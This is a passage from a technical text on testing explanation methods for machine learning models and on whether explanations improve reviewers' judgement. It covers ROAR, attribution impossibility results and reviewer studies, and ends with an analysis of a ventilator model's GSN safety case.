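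On three large image collections, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking under ROAR, and often worse. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of an explanation did far better. One squares the copies before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. The experiment required training five new networks on each of 540 modified datasets, which few development teams would have the resources to do.

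ROAR also has a conceptual weakness, because it tests new networks instead of the one the developer wants to explain. Suppose a hospital's records contain the same oxygen reading twice and the model uses only the first copy. A faithful explanation ranks that copy highest, but when ROAR deletes it and trains a new model, the new model uses the second copy and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues suggest deleting inputs in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would reveal such duplicates.

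*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that an explanation can score better under ROAR after losing all its information about the model. In the paper's example, the correct answer depends only on the first of two inputs. If a model wrongly relies on the second input, a faithful explanation will rank that input highest. The explanation then scores badly, because a new model trained without the second input can still find the answer from the first. An explanation that always ranks the first input highest scores well, whatever the model does. ROAR can therefore give a low score to a faithful explanation of a faulty model, which is the kind of explanation an assessor most needs.

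In practice, ROAR is biased towards deletions that form solid patches. Blurring a heat map adds no information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Retrained networks were right 62% of the time when 90% of each bird photograph was deleted as scattered random pixels, but only 5.3% of the time when the same area was deleted as one random rectangle.

ROAD, a later variant, fills in the deleted pixels instead of retraining the network. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), it was meant to address the problem that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the answer. If a map for a handwritten zero marks a ring of pixels, a new network can learn to recognise the ring-shaped hole. However, Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

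These tests often contradict each other. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, finds that deletion, ROAR, ROAD and insertion (which adds the top-ranked pixels to an empty or blurred image) rank explanation methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a nonsensical heat map that can outscore leading methods on existing measures.

A small, realistic deletion is more useful in a safety case than a benchmark score. Engineers can adapt the aircraft test proposed earlier, including its control edit, to any highlighted region if they can replace that region with something the camera might have recorded.

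### Using models with known reasons

Engineers can also test an explanation method on a model where they already know how each feature affects the prediction, such as an additive model. If each curve averages zero over the training patients and the model has no pair terms, a feature's Shapley value, measured in log odds, should equal the height of its curve at the patient's value. In a pneumonia model with the age curve described earlier, the software should return +0.35 for age for an 86-year-old. If it returns 0.10, the team has found an error in its software or settings before using them on an opaque model.

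For images, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* trained networks on pictures that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. An explanation passes if it highlights that object and not the other. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. The experiments with planted hospital tags also check explanations against a known reason for the model's decision, but in those experiments the reason was a fault.

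*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tests measures of faithfulness against known answers. It scores one perfect explanation and two that the researchers had partly or wholly randomised with each measure, and checks whether the scores put them in the right order. Only SURF, the paper's own measure, passed. The researchers had an interest in that result, but a team can easily repeat the check with whatever measure it plans to report.

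An explanation method may work on a simple artificial model and still fail on a complex real one. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) avoids artificial models by training many equally accurate models on the real data and checking whether their explanations are consistent with how the models behave. If the explanations barely differ between models, the method may be missing real differences. The checks don't require a known correct explanation, but they test only for consistency, so an explanation that passes could still be wrong. The experiments used only 50 test cases, and the paper leaves complex deep networks to future work.

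### Stability under small changes

Two inputs that are nearly identical, and that the model treats in the same way, should have similar explanations. One measure of instability is

max ‖E(*x*) − E(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖

where E is the explanation and *x*′ ranges over inputs close to *x*. For a ventilator model, engineers might vary each measurement within the error of its sensor and keep only the copies whose score hardly changes. The explanation fails if sedation is the main reason for one copy and age for the next.

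The catalogue of tests in *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes a stricter version, in which engineers change the input and the model together so that the output stays the same. Suppose a model computes 3*x* and the input is 2, so the output is 6. The engineers add 5 to every input and change the model to 3*x* − 15, so the output is still 6. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 3 × 2 = 6 before the change and 3 × 7 = 21 after it. Integrated gradients also gives 21 if the reference stays at zero, but it gives 6 if the engineers shift the reference to 5. With the reference left at zero, the explanation depends on where zero is on the input scale, which is one more reason to choose the reference deliberately.

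An explanation method that names the same feature for every patient is perfectly stable, so stability doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. When explanations differ between two similar patients, the cause may be that the model itself switches from one rule to another. A faithful explanation has to reflect that switch, and in that case the engineers should investigate the model.

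All these tests depend on the developer being honest. A model's owner can make post-hoc explanations misleading, so an assessor with reason to doubt them should ask to query the model directly.

### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as a disagreement when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Different numerical values alone didn't count, since the methods use different scales.

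The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest are

feature agreement = (features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

rank agreement = (features in the same position in both lists) / *k*

For example, suppose one method's top three features are, in order, prior offences, age and length of stay, and another's are age, prior offences and sex. Feature agreement is 2/3, but rank agreement is 0.

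They then compared six methods on four datasets. On the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, the methods agreed fairly well on which five mattered most, though two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average. Over all seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. Agreement was worse on news articles, with rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs.

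On images, the explanation methods agreed more when they scored whole segments than when they scored single pixels. Rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored segments, had a correlation of 0.90, while those from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement also tended to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model, so it may be worst for the models that developers most need to explain.

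In a second study, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was one of the options and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7.0%. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- 33% thought one method was better in general, for instance because its paper was newer or its theory more rigorous.
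- 32% preferred the explanation that matched their intuition.
- 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit tables of data.

None of these reasons is a test of whether the explanation is faithful to this model, and the second only favors plausible explanations. The researchers also asked how people settled disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who had met the problem, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to settle it, and two would measure faithfulness. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86% combines the first two groups, 12 of the 14 people, so it is only a rough guide to the profession.

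Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that an explanation is true to the model. Two methods that share a flaw can give the same wrong answer. Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes, and then some of the agreement comes from the training.

### What attributions provably cannot show

Engineers often use an attribution to predict how the model would respond to a change, for example whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than guessing at such predictions. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if its attributions add up to the whole difference between the model's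 output for the case and its output for the reference. It is linear if, when a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

A model with one feature shows why. Let the reference be 0 and the applicant's value be 1, and compare

Model 1: f(*x*) = *x*

Model 2: f(*x*) = 3*x* up to *x* = 0.5, and 2 − *x* above that

Both models output 0 for the reference and 1 for the applicant, so a complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But slightly increasing the feature's value raises the output of Model 1 and lowers the output of Model 2. The attribution therefore can't be used to tell which model is scoring the applicant.

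The theorem generalises this. Suppose an engineer has two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a case, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and chooses between them by looking only at the attribution. Let Spec be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that the engineer correctly accepts it. Let Sens be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that the engineer correctly rejects the first. Then

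Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both. A useful test would have both close to 1, which the theorem rules out.

Two conditions must hold. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the reference must include values outside the range the engineer is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the case and almost any other way further away from it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

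The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that an attribution is misleading for any particular trained network. To test this in practice, the researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was hard because it treated each pixel as a feature, and a single pixel seldom matters.

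Attribution is still useful in several ways. All the methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the plain gradient is reliable for a small enough change. An attribution also correctly divides the difference between a case and its reference, as long as nobody reads it as a prediction. Engineers can still use attribution to find suspicious cues, as in the search for shortcuts, because they then test each cue by altering it.

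That last step is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to query the model directly. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the output changes by more than ε when a feature moves by up to δ, and knows that the output can't change faster than L per unit. If the engineer tries *n* random values and reports any change larger than ε, there are no false alarms, and the chance of detecting a sensitive model is at least

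1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a chance of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, the researchers estimate that a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. A computer can run these quickly, but an engineer has to suspect the watermark first, and L is rarely known for a deep network.

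Other proofs concern stable explanations, which change smoothly from case to case. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven showing that these explanations can give the wrong advice where the right advice switches from raising a feature's value to lowering it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where complete here means ordering every pair of features. If two blood tests carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first and another an equally good model that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it can't be stable. Software has verified the proof's logic, but not that its assumptions fit a given product. An engineer can avoid the conflict by reporting the two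 tests as tied.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can't show that a particular decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues proved for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors that when an explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, it shows only that the model is wrong on some similar case. Developers can still look for such cases and correct the model.

### Explanations with formal guarantees

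Some explanations come with a proof. The usual kind is a sufficient reason, a set of features S whose values fix the decision whatever the others are:

f(*x*′) = f(*x*) for every permitted *x*′ that matches *x* on S

The small credit model used earlier refuses anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with savings scores 10 or 20, depending on missed payments, so having savings is a sufficient reason for approval. For the applicant with no savings and a missed payment, the sufficient reason for refusal is the two problems together, because having no savings alone scores 30 and a missed payment alone scores 20. Unlike the Shapley values for this applicant, this result doesn't depend on a reference input.

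For an image, S is a set of pixels, and the proof covers every image in which the other pixels change by up to a stated amount, but not larger changes. If these include images no camera could produce, S may have to contain so many pixels that the engineer learns very little from it.

Model size is the main obstacle to exact explanations. Software can quickly find sufficient reasons for a single decision tree's output by following its branches. In a common type of neural network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Proof software rules out most of these without checking them individually, but the work can still grow exponentially. Researchers have mostly demonstrated exact explanations on small networks, such as ones that read handwritten digits, whereas the image network that Hooker and colleagues tested has about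 25 million weights.

For a large model, engineers can settle for a statistical guarantee. They hold the features in S fixed, fill in the rest from randomly chosen real cases, and count how often the decision changes. The arithmetic is the same as for failure-free trials, so 300 independent draws without a change support an upper bound of about 1% on how often the decision would change.

### A minimum set of checks

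A team should agree its pass criteria with the assessor before it runs any of these checks, and use the settings it will report in the safety case:

| Check | What the team does | Reject the explanation if |
|---|---|---|
| Known reasons | Runs the same software on an additive model trained on the same data | Attributions differ from the known contributions by more than sampling error |
| Randomisation | Randomises every layer, or retrains on shuffled labels, and compares signed attributions | They barely change |
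| Deletion | Replaces the top-ranked inputs with realistic values, then does the same to an equal number of random inputs | The first change affects the output no more than the second |
| Stability | Changes the random seed, then adds realistic measurement noise that leaves the output almost unchanged | The main reasons change |
| Direct query | Alters the feature named in the safety claim and measures the output | The output doesn't respond as claimed |

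The direct query matters most because it tests the claim itself. The other four help the team decide whether an explanation is good enough to use when choosing which claims to test.

When two methods disagree, the team can apply this rule:

1. Compare the settings. If the methods explain different outputs or use different references, they may both be right about different questions.
2. Discard any method that failed a check.
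3. Restate the disagreement as a prediction about the model's output, and test it by changing the input.
4. If no test settles it, report both explanations and make no safety claim that depends on either.

In the credit example, the two attributions disagree about savings because they use different references, so both can stay in the file. The file can't include a claim that the model hardly uses savings, because giving the applicant savings lowers the score by 50 points.

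## Testing whether explanations improve human judgement

An explanation can pass every check of faithfulness and still not improve a decision, because someone has to read it, notice that a reason is wrong, and reject or repair the model. A developer who wants to rely on explanations in a safety case should therefore test whether they help readers judge the model, as well as testing the explanation method. Researchers have run many experiments on readers, but most studied people using a system rather than people reviewing one before release.

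### Designing the test

The test should ask participants to make a decision that readers of the explanation will face. An assessor has to accept or reject a model, an engineer has to find a fault, and a safety team has to predict where the model will go wrong. Ratings of trust are easier to collect but can't replace these decisions. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 118 people saw explanations produced by counterfactuals, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. Counterfactuals scored best on questionnaires about understanding, trust and satisfaction, but a persuasive explanation of a bad model might also score well on those questionnaires.

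A test of whether explanations improve human judgement must include some faulty models or outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the advice more often will improve their accuracy.

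The test also needs sound models, because a reader who rejects everything will catch every fault. A simple score takes both into account:

discrimination = (share of faulty models rejected) − (share of sound models rejected)

Suppose that readers without explanations reject 50% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones, while readers with explanations reject 70% and 30%. Both groups score 0.40, the difference between their two rejection rates. The explanations made readers more likely to reject both kinds of model, but no better at telling them apart.

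The comparison group should receive the same material as the others, including the model's test results, but no explanation. Another group can receive a meaningless explanation, to test whether any picture would make people pay more attention. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people given uninformative explanations were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people given none. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which clinicians unknowingly received shuffled explanations of insulin doses in 10 cases.

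If a test asks people to predict a model's errors, knowing the right answer shouldn't be enough to succeed. In one experiment in *Sparks of Explainability*, 242 people tried to predict the outputs of a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. The classifier was right on half of the examples, so a person who could only tell the animals apart would predict its output correctly half the time.

### Data scientists reviewing a model

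In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) came closest to studying a review before release. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and an explanation tool. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six of the data scientists had an additive model with its curves, and five had SHAP values for boosted trees.

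The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. The model's predictions then jumped at exactly 38.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit a model for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
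| Missing ages replaced by the average | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer recorded under three names | 1 of 11 |

On average, each participant noticed about 2.5 of the six problems. The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. The researchers also asked a question about each affected feature, a hint that a real reviewer doesn't get. Participants could notice the top two problems in the table without reading much from the charts. They noticed the other four in only 11 of 44 chances, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

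Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness above neutral. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the chart scores meant in explanations of a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for explanations of the whole model.

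Neither study had a group without explanations, so they don't show whether the tools made participants' judgements better or worse than ordinary test results would have. The participants also had less at stake than someone assessing a medical device. Still, they were the kind of people who build such devices, and they used popular tools on faults that occur in real projects.

### Readable models and missed errors

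In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether an interpretable model, whose readers don't depend on a separate explanation, avoids the problem. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. All those who had a model saw the same apartments and predictions. Only the display varied, showing a model with two features or eight, with its coefficients visible or hidden.

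In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On typical apartments, everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

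The researchers suspect that the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Consistent with this, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions and estimating typical prices. The researchers found that pattern only after looking at the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

### Clinicians shown biased models

Professional expertise might help readers recognise a bad reason for a prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Each clinician read case descriptions, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with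 a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see heat maps explaining the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted areas well away from the lungs that showed signs of age, such as low bone density.

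| What clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, the heat maps were associated with an improvement of 2.3 points, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The study can't rule out a modest benefit, though even a gain of 7.2 points would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions.

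These clinicians were diagnosing patients, not deciding whether a model was fit for use. Someone reviewing a model before release can compare hundreds of heat maps and would have a better chance of noticing that they keep highlighting bone. But the result undermines the assumption that a medical expert will reject a prediction when its explanation highlights the wrong part of an image.

### Recent meta-analyses

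In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined results from 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given AI advice without explanations (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effect.

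In a typical case from the imaging review, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and part of it could have come from looking at the scans again.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, are more optimistic. They reanalysed 74 studies that compared a person working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. Hedges' *g* expresses the difference in standard deviations. When people received explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, the combination did worse (*g* = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they received both, *g* was 0.30, though the interval of −0.18 to 0.48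 includes zero.

They suggest that people need feedback to learn when to trust the AI. The evidence is indirect because none of the studies assigned feedback at random, and only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback. If the interpretation is right, many experiments may underestimate what trained readers can do, because the typical experiment lasted one session, with 30 cases and no feedback.

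These results don't overturn the earlier experiments, but they make training a more promising remedy than a new type of chart. They carry over to reviewers to different degrees:

| Source | People and task | What carries over to a reviewer before release |
|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | Data scientists examining a model | Most of it, since the readers, tools and faults are similar |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Live users from the public estimating prices | The risk that detail distracts from an unusual case |
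| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians as live users | The risk that experts accept a prediction with a bad reason |
| Haag | Live users of decision support | Little, since the analysis excludes developers diagnosing models |
| Berger and colleagues | Mostly live users with AI advice | The possible value of practice with feedback |

### When confidence exceeds accuracy

The main danger in a review is that an explanation makes reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Suppose reviewers judge 60% of models correctly with or without explanations, but explanations raise their average confidence from 65% to 80%. They then overestimate their accuracy by 20 percentage points instead of 5, and are less likely to ask for another test.

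Comments collected by Kaur and colleagues suggest that a reader can see a clear chart, think of a story that would explain it, and take the story as confirmation that the chart is right. After seeing a chart with scrambled feature names, one participant wrote that education, private employment and marriage indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". Others trusted a tool because many people use it.

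The evidence that explanations make readers more confident is weaker than the evidence that confident readers miss faults. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people's confidence was 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale for the readable two-feature model than for the opaque eight-feature one, but their decisions followed both models equally closely. In the second experiment, confidence did not differ significantly between the two models.

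*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate at classifying buildings by architectural style, both while they worked with the AI and when they later worked alone. Studies of this kind usually measure the joint accuracy of the person and the AI, so lower accuracy could come from misplaced trust, misunderstanding or both. A reviewer test can separate these causes by including questions about what the model relies on as well as whether reviewers would accept it.

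### Where explanations helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which experts in factory and medical inspection did better with heat maps than with unexplained AI. This is probably because an inspector can check the highlighted spot for a defect. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had a harder task, because they had to infer from a highlighted bone that the model was using the patient's age.

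Explanations can also prompt people to reconsider their own judgement. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, some readers who were initially wrong, as was the AI, switched to the correct answer after seeing the explanation of the AI's mistake. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts could delegate each prediction task to an AI. Experts who had received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more effectively. Both studies concern live use, but a reviewer also has to know when to ask for someone else's expertise.

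The apartment experiments include an example of explanations helping during design. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that their model placed a high value on bathrooms whatever the number of bedrooms, and used this to construct apartments that it would overprice. The model's coefficients distracted users during a pricing task, but they helped the researchers find this weakness because the researchers were looking for inputs that would break the model.

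### Measures that have some evidence

Some evidence supports recording expectations before seeing an explanation. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, 1,000 people priced all 12 apartments before learning that they would get help from a model. Those who then saw the model's coefficients corrected its errors about as well as those who didn't, so the harm found in the first two experiments did not recur. The researchers had also changed other parts of the procedure, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this precaution. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants gave a practical reason for it, saying that a tool's output was hard to evaluate without a hypothesis.

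Warnings about unusual cases have stronger support. In the fourth apartment experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of the 800 participants saw a message about odd combinations of rooms. People who saw it corrected the model more, and showing the model's coefficients no longer made a significant difference. In the experiments with planted faults, people clearly rejected faulty models only when they had both a warning and a concept test. A team can list the rarest combinations of features beside the explanations, but it needs a separate method to find them.

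Interfaces can also make people think before accepting advice, for instance by asking them to give their own answer first. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a study that found they can reduce over-reliance on AI.

Feedback is easier to give in training than in a real review, where a wrong approval may go unnoticed for years. A team can have its reviewers assess old models with known faults and tell them the faults after each one. It can also check that the reviewers understand the charts. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who read the charts more accurately and had used machine learning for longer gave lower deployment ratings, although this analysis was exploratory. People also read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and found them less demanding.

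### Running a reviewer test

Suppose a company wants to know whether feature attributions help reviewers catch a ventilator model that relies on the make of the machine. It recruits 20 reviewers who did not work on the model and randomly assigns them to two groups of ten. Both groups receive the data description and test results, and one also receives the attributions. A rejection counts only if the reviewer names the fault, since a reviewer might reject the model for an irrelevant reason.

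Suppose a company gives attributions to ten of 20 reviewers, and 12 of the 20 catch the fault. If attributions had no effect, at least nine of those 12 would be in the attribution group about 1% of the time, so a split of nine to three would be hard to dismiss as luck. At least seven would be in that group about 32% of the time, so the company would learn very little from a split of seven to five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of reviewers who catch the fault, it would need about 90 reviewers in each group.

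Few companies have that many reviewers, so each reviewer can judge several models, some with attributions and some without, in random order. The models should contain different faults, because a reviewer who has found that one model relies on the make of the machine will look for the same fault in the others. The set should also include sound models and models with faults that attributions are poor at revealing, such as an image model's reliance on blur. One person's judgements are not independent of each other, so the analysis has to account for differences between reviewers and between models.

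The company should set the pass criterion in advance and report the reviewers' experience, the time they had, and both rejection rates. If the attributions don't measurably improve the reviewers' judgement, the company shouldn't present their approval as evidence that the model's reasons are acceptable.

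## Writing explanations into a safety case

After computing and testing its explanations, a team has to tell an assessor which safety claim each one supports. Engineers often show this in a diagram, where missing evidence is easier to spot than in a long document. Jia and colleagues drew one for their ventilator network, and both its structure and its weak points are instructive.

### How a GSN diagram works

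Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses a different symbol for each part of an argument:

- A rectangle contains a goal, which is a claim the developers want to establish.
- A slanted box contains a strategy, which explains how they divide a goal into smaller ones.
- A rounded box gives context, such as the definition of a requirement.
- A circle contains a solution, which is a reference to evidence.
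- A diamond marks any part of the argument that the developers haven't finished.

The reader starts at the top goal of the safety case diagram and checks, at each level, whether the goals or evidence below are enough to establish the goal above. A diagram can follow every rule of the notation and still contain a bad argument.

Jia and colleagues' top goal is that the network meets its safety requirement, the timely prediction of readiness for extubation. Their strategy is to go through the phases of development in turn:

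| Goal | Evidence | State |
|---|---|---|
| The data are conformant, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None in the argument | Undeveloped |
| The choice of algorithm weighed performance against explainability | Performance of six models | Complete |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Partly developed |
| The software is correct and repeatable | None in the argument | Undeveloped |
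| The network performs well | Performance of six models | Complete |
| The network is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partly developed |
| The network relies on valid clinical factors | Feature ranking, published evidence and clinicians' opinions | Complete |

Explanations provide the evidence for three of these goals. The gap in the first row is serious because, according to the researchers themselves, explaining how the data meet those five criteria can matter at least as much as explaining the model.

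### Choosing and training the network

The researchers compared six models on the same data:

| Model | AUC, with reported 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 ± 0.010 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 ± 0.000 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 ± 0.000 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 ± 0.008 |
| Another neural network | 0.784 ± 0.031 |
| Random forest | 0.748 ± 0.040 |

Logistic regression fails to rank a ready case above one that is not ready in 17.3% of pairs, compared with 7.7% for the convolutional network. This substantial gap supports the choice of an opaque model, but the comparison has problems. An interval of ±0.000 can't include the chance variation in which patients the researchers tested, so it probably reflects only differences between training runs. A random forest usually does at least as well as a single decision tree, but here it did worse, which may mean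 that the researchers tuned the alternatives less carefully than the network. They also didn't test an additive model with curves built from trees, which would have been a stronger interpretable alternative.

The same table then serves as evidence that the network performs well, but beating five other models doesn't show that a model is good enough. Suppose patients are ready for extubation in 200 of 10,000 patient-hours. A model with a similar AUC might detect 85% of those hours and give a false alarm in 15% of the others. It would make 170 correct predictions of readiness and 1,470 premature ones, so about nine in ten of its "ready" predictions would be wrong. An assessor needs the error rates at the threshold the hospital will use, and a requirement that sets limits for them, which the word "timely" doesn't do.

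The evidence on training concerns the researchers' decision to exclude failed extubations. They made it after finding three among the 15 training records that most harmed one prediction. Whether three is a lot depends on how common failed extubations were in the training data. If they made up a tenth of the records, a random draw of 15 would include at least three about 18% of the time. Among the most influential records of failed extubations, more had harmed the prediction than helped it. This is better evidence, but it still concerns a single test patient. Excluding patients with failed extubations changed the network's accuracy only slightly.

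The exclusion also raises a new question for the safety case, because patients whose extubation failed may have had the tube removed too early, which is the hazard the requirement is meant to control. The developers should keep some of these patients for testing and report how often the network classifies them as ready for extubation.

### The feature ranking and the clinical checklist

To rank the features, Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the activity of each unit in a network with its activity for a reference input. They averaged the results over the whole dataset. The five leading features were:

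1. the sedation score
2. the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied
3. the ventilator mode
4. the peak pressure as the patient breathes in
5. the pressure that the ventilator maintains at the end of each breath

The first matches the checklist's entry on patients being cooperative and free of pain. The second and fifth match its entry on ventilator support. The researchers give clinical reasons for the other two: some modes don't suit patients who breathe for themselves, and a high peak pressure shows that the ventilator is working hard. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero, as the researchers expected.

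The network's ranking may match the checklist for another reason. Clinicians choose the oxygen fraction, the ventilator mode and the pressure at the end of each breath, and they change these settings when they think a patient is nearly ready. The network may therefore have learned to recognise a decision that clinicians had already begun to carry out. Its ranking would still match the checklist and it would look accurate on past records, but it would be of little use at the bedside. Developers could check this by measuring its accuracy only in the hours before clinicians changed any of the settings.

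The reference input is also a problem. The researchers set every feature to its lowest value in the dataset, which describes a patient with the lowest age, blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen all at once. No such patient exists, so the training data provide little evidence of what the network should output for one. The team could repeat the ranking with several real patients as references and check whether the same features rank highest.

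The argument includes a separate goal that the choice of explanation method is reasonable. The evidence for this goal is that DeepLIFT can handle gradients that jump or level off. That is a fair reason to try the method, but testing how faithful its explanations are on the network itself would support the goal better.

### Why one patient's counterfactuals don't show robustness

For the robustness goal, the researchers took one patient whom the network expected to need continued ventilation. They used a program called DiCE to find changes that would reverse the prediction, while keeping features such as age and gender fixed. A dash means no change:

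| Feature | Patient | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous breathing trial | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Ventilator mode | CMV/ASSIST/AutoFlow | PCV+ | SIMV/PSV | SIMV/PSV |
| Pressure at end of breath | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Arterial oxygen pressure | 124 | 108 | 118 | — |
| Respiratory rate | 24 | 26 | — | — |
| Blood oxygen saturation | 98 | — | — | 96 |
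| Volume of each breath | 541 | — | — | 560 |
| Oxygen in air supplied | 100% | — | 40% | — |
| Heart rate | 119 | — | 110 | — |
| Mean airway pressure | 14 | — | 10 | — |
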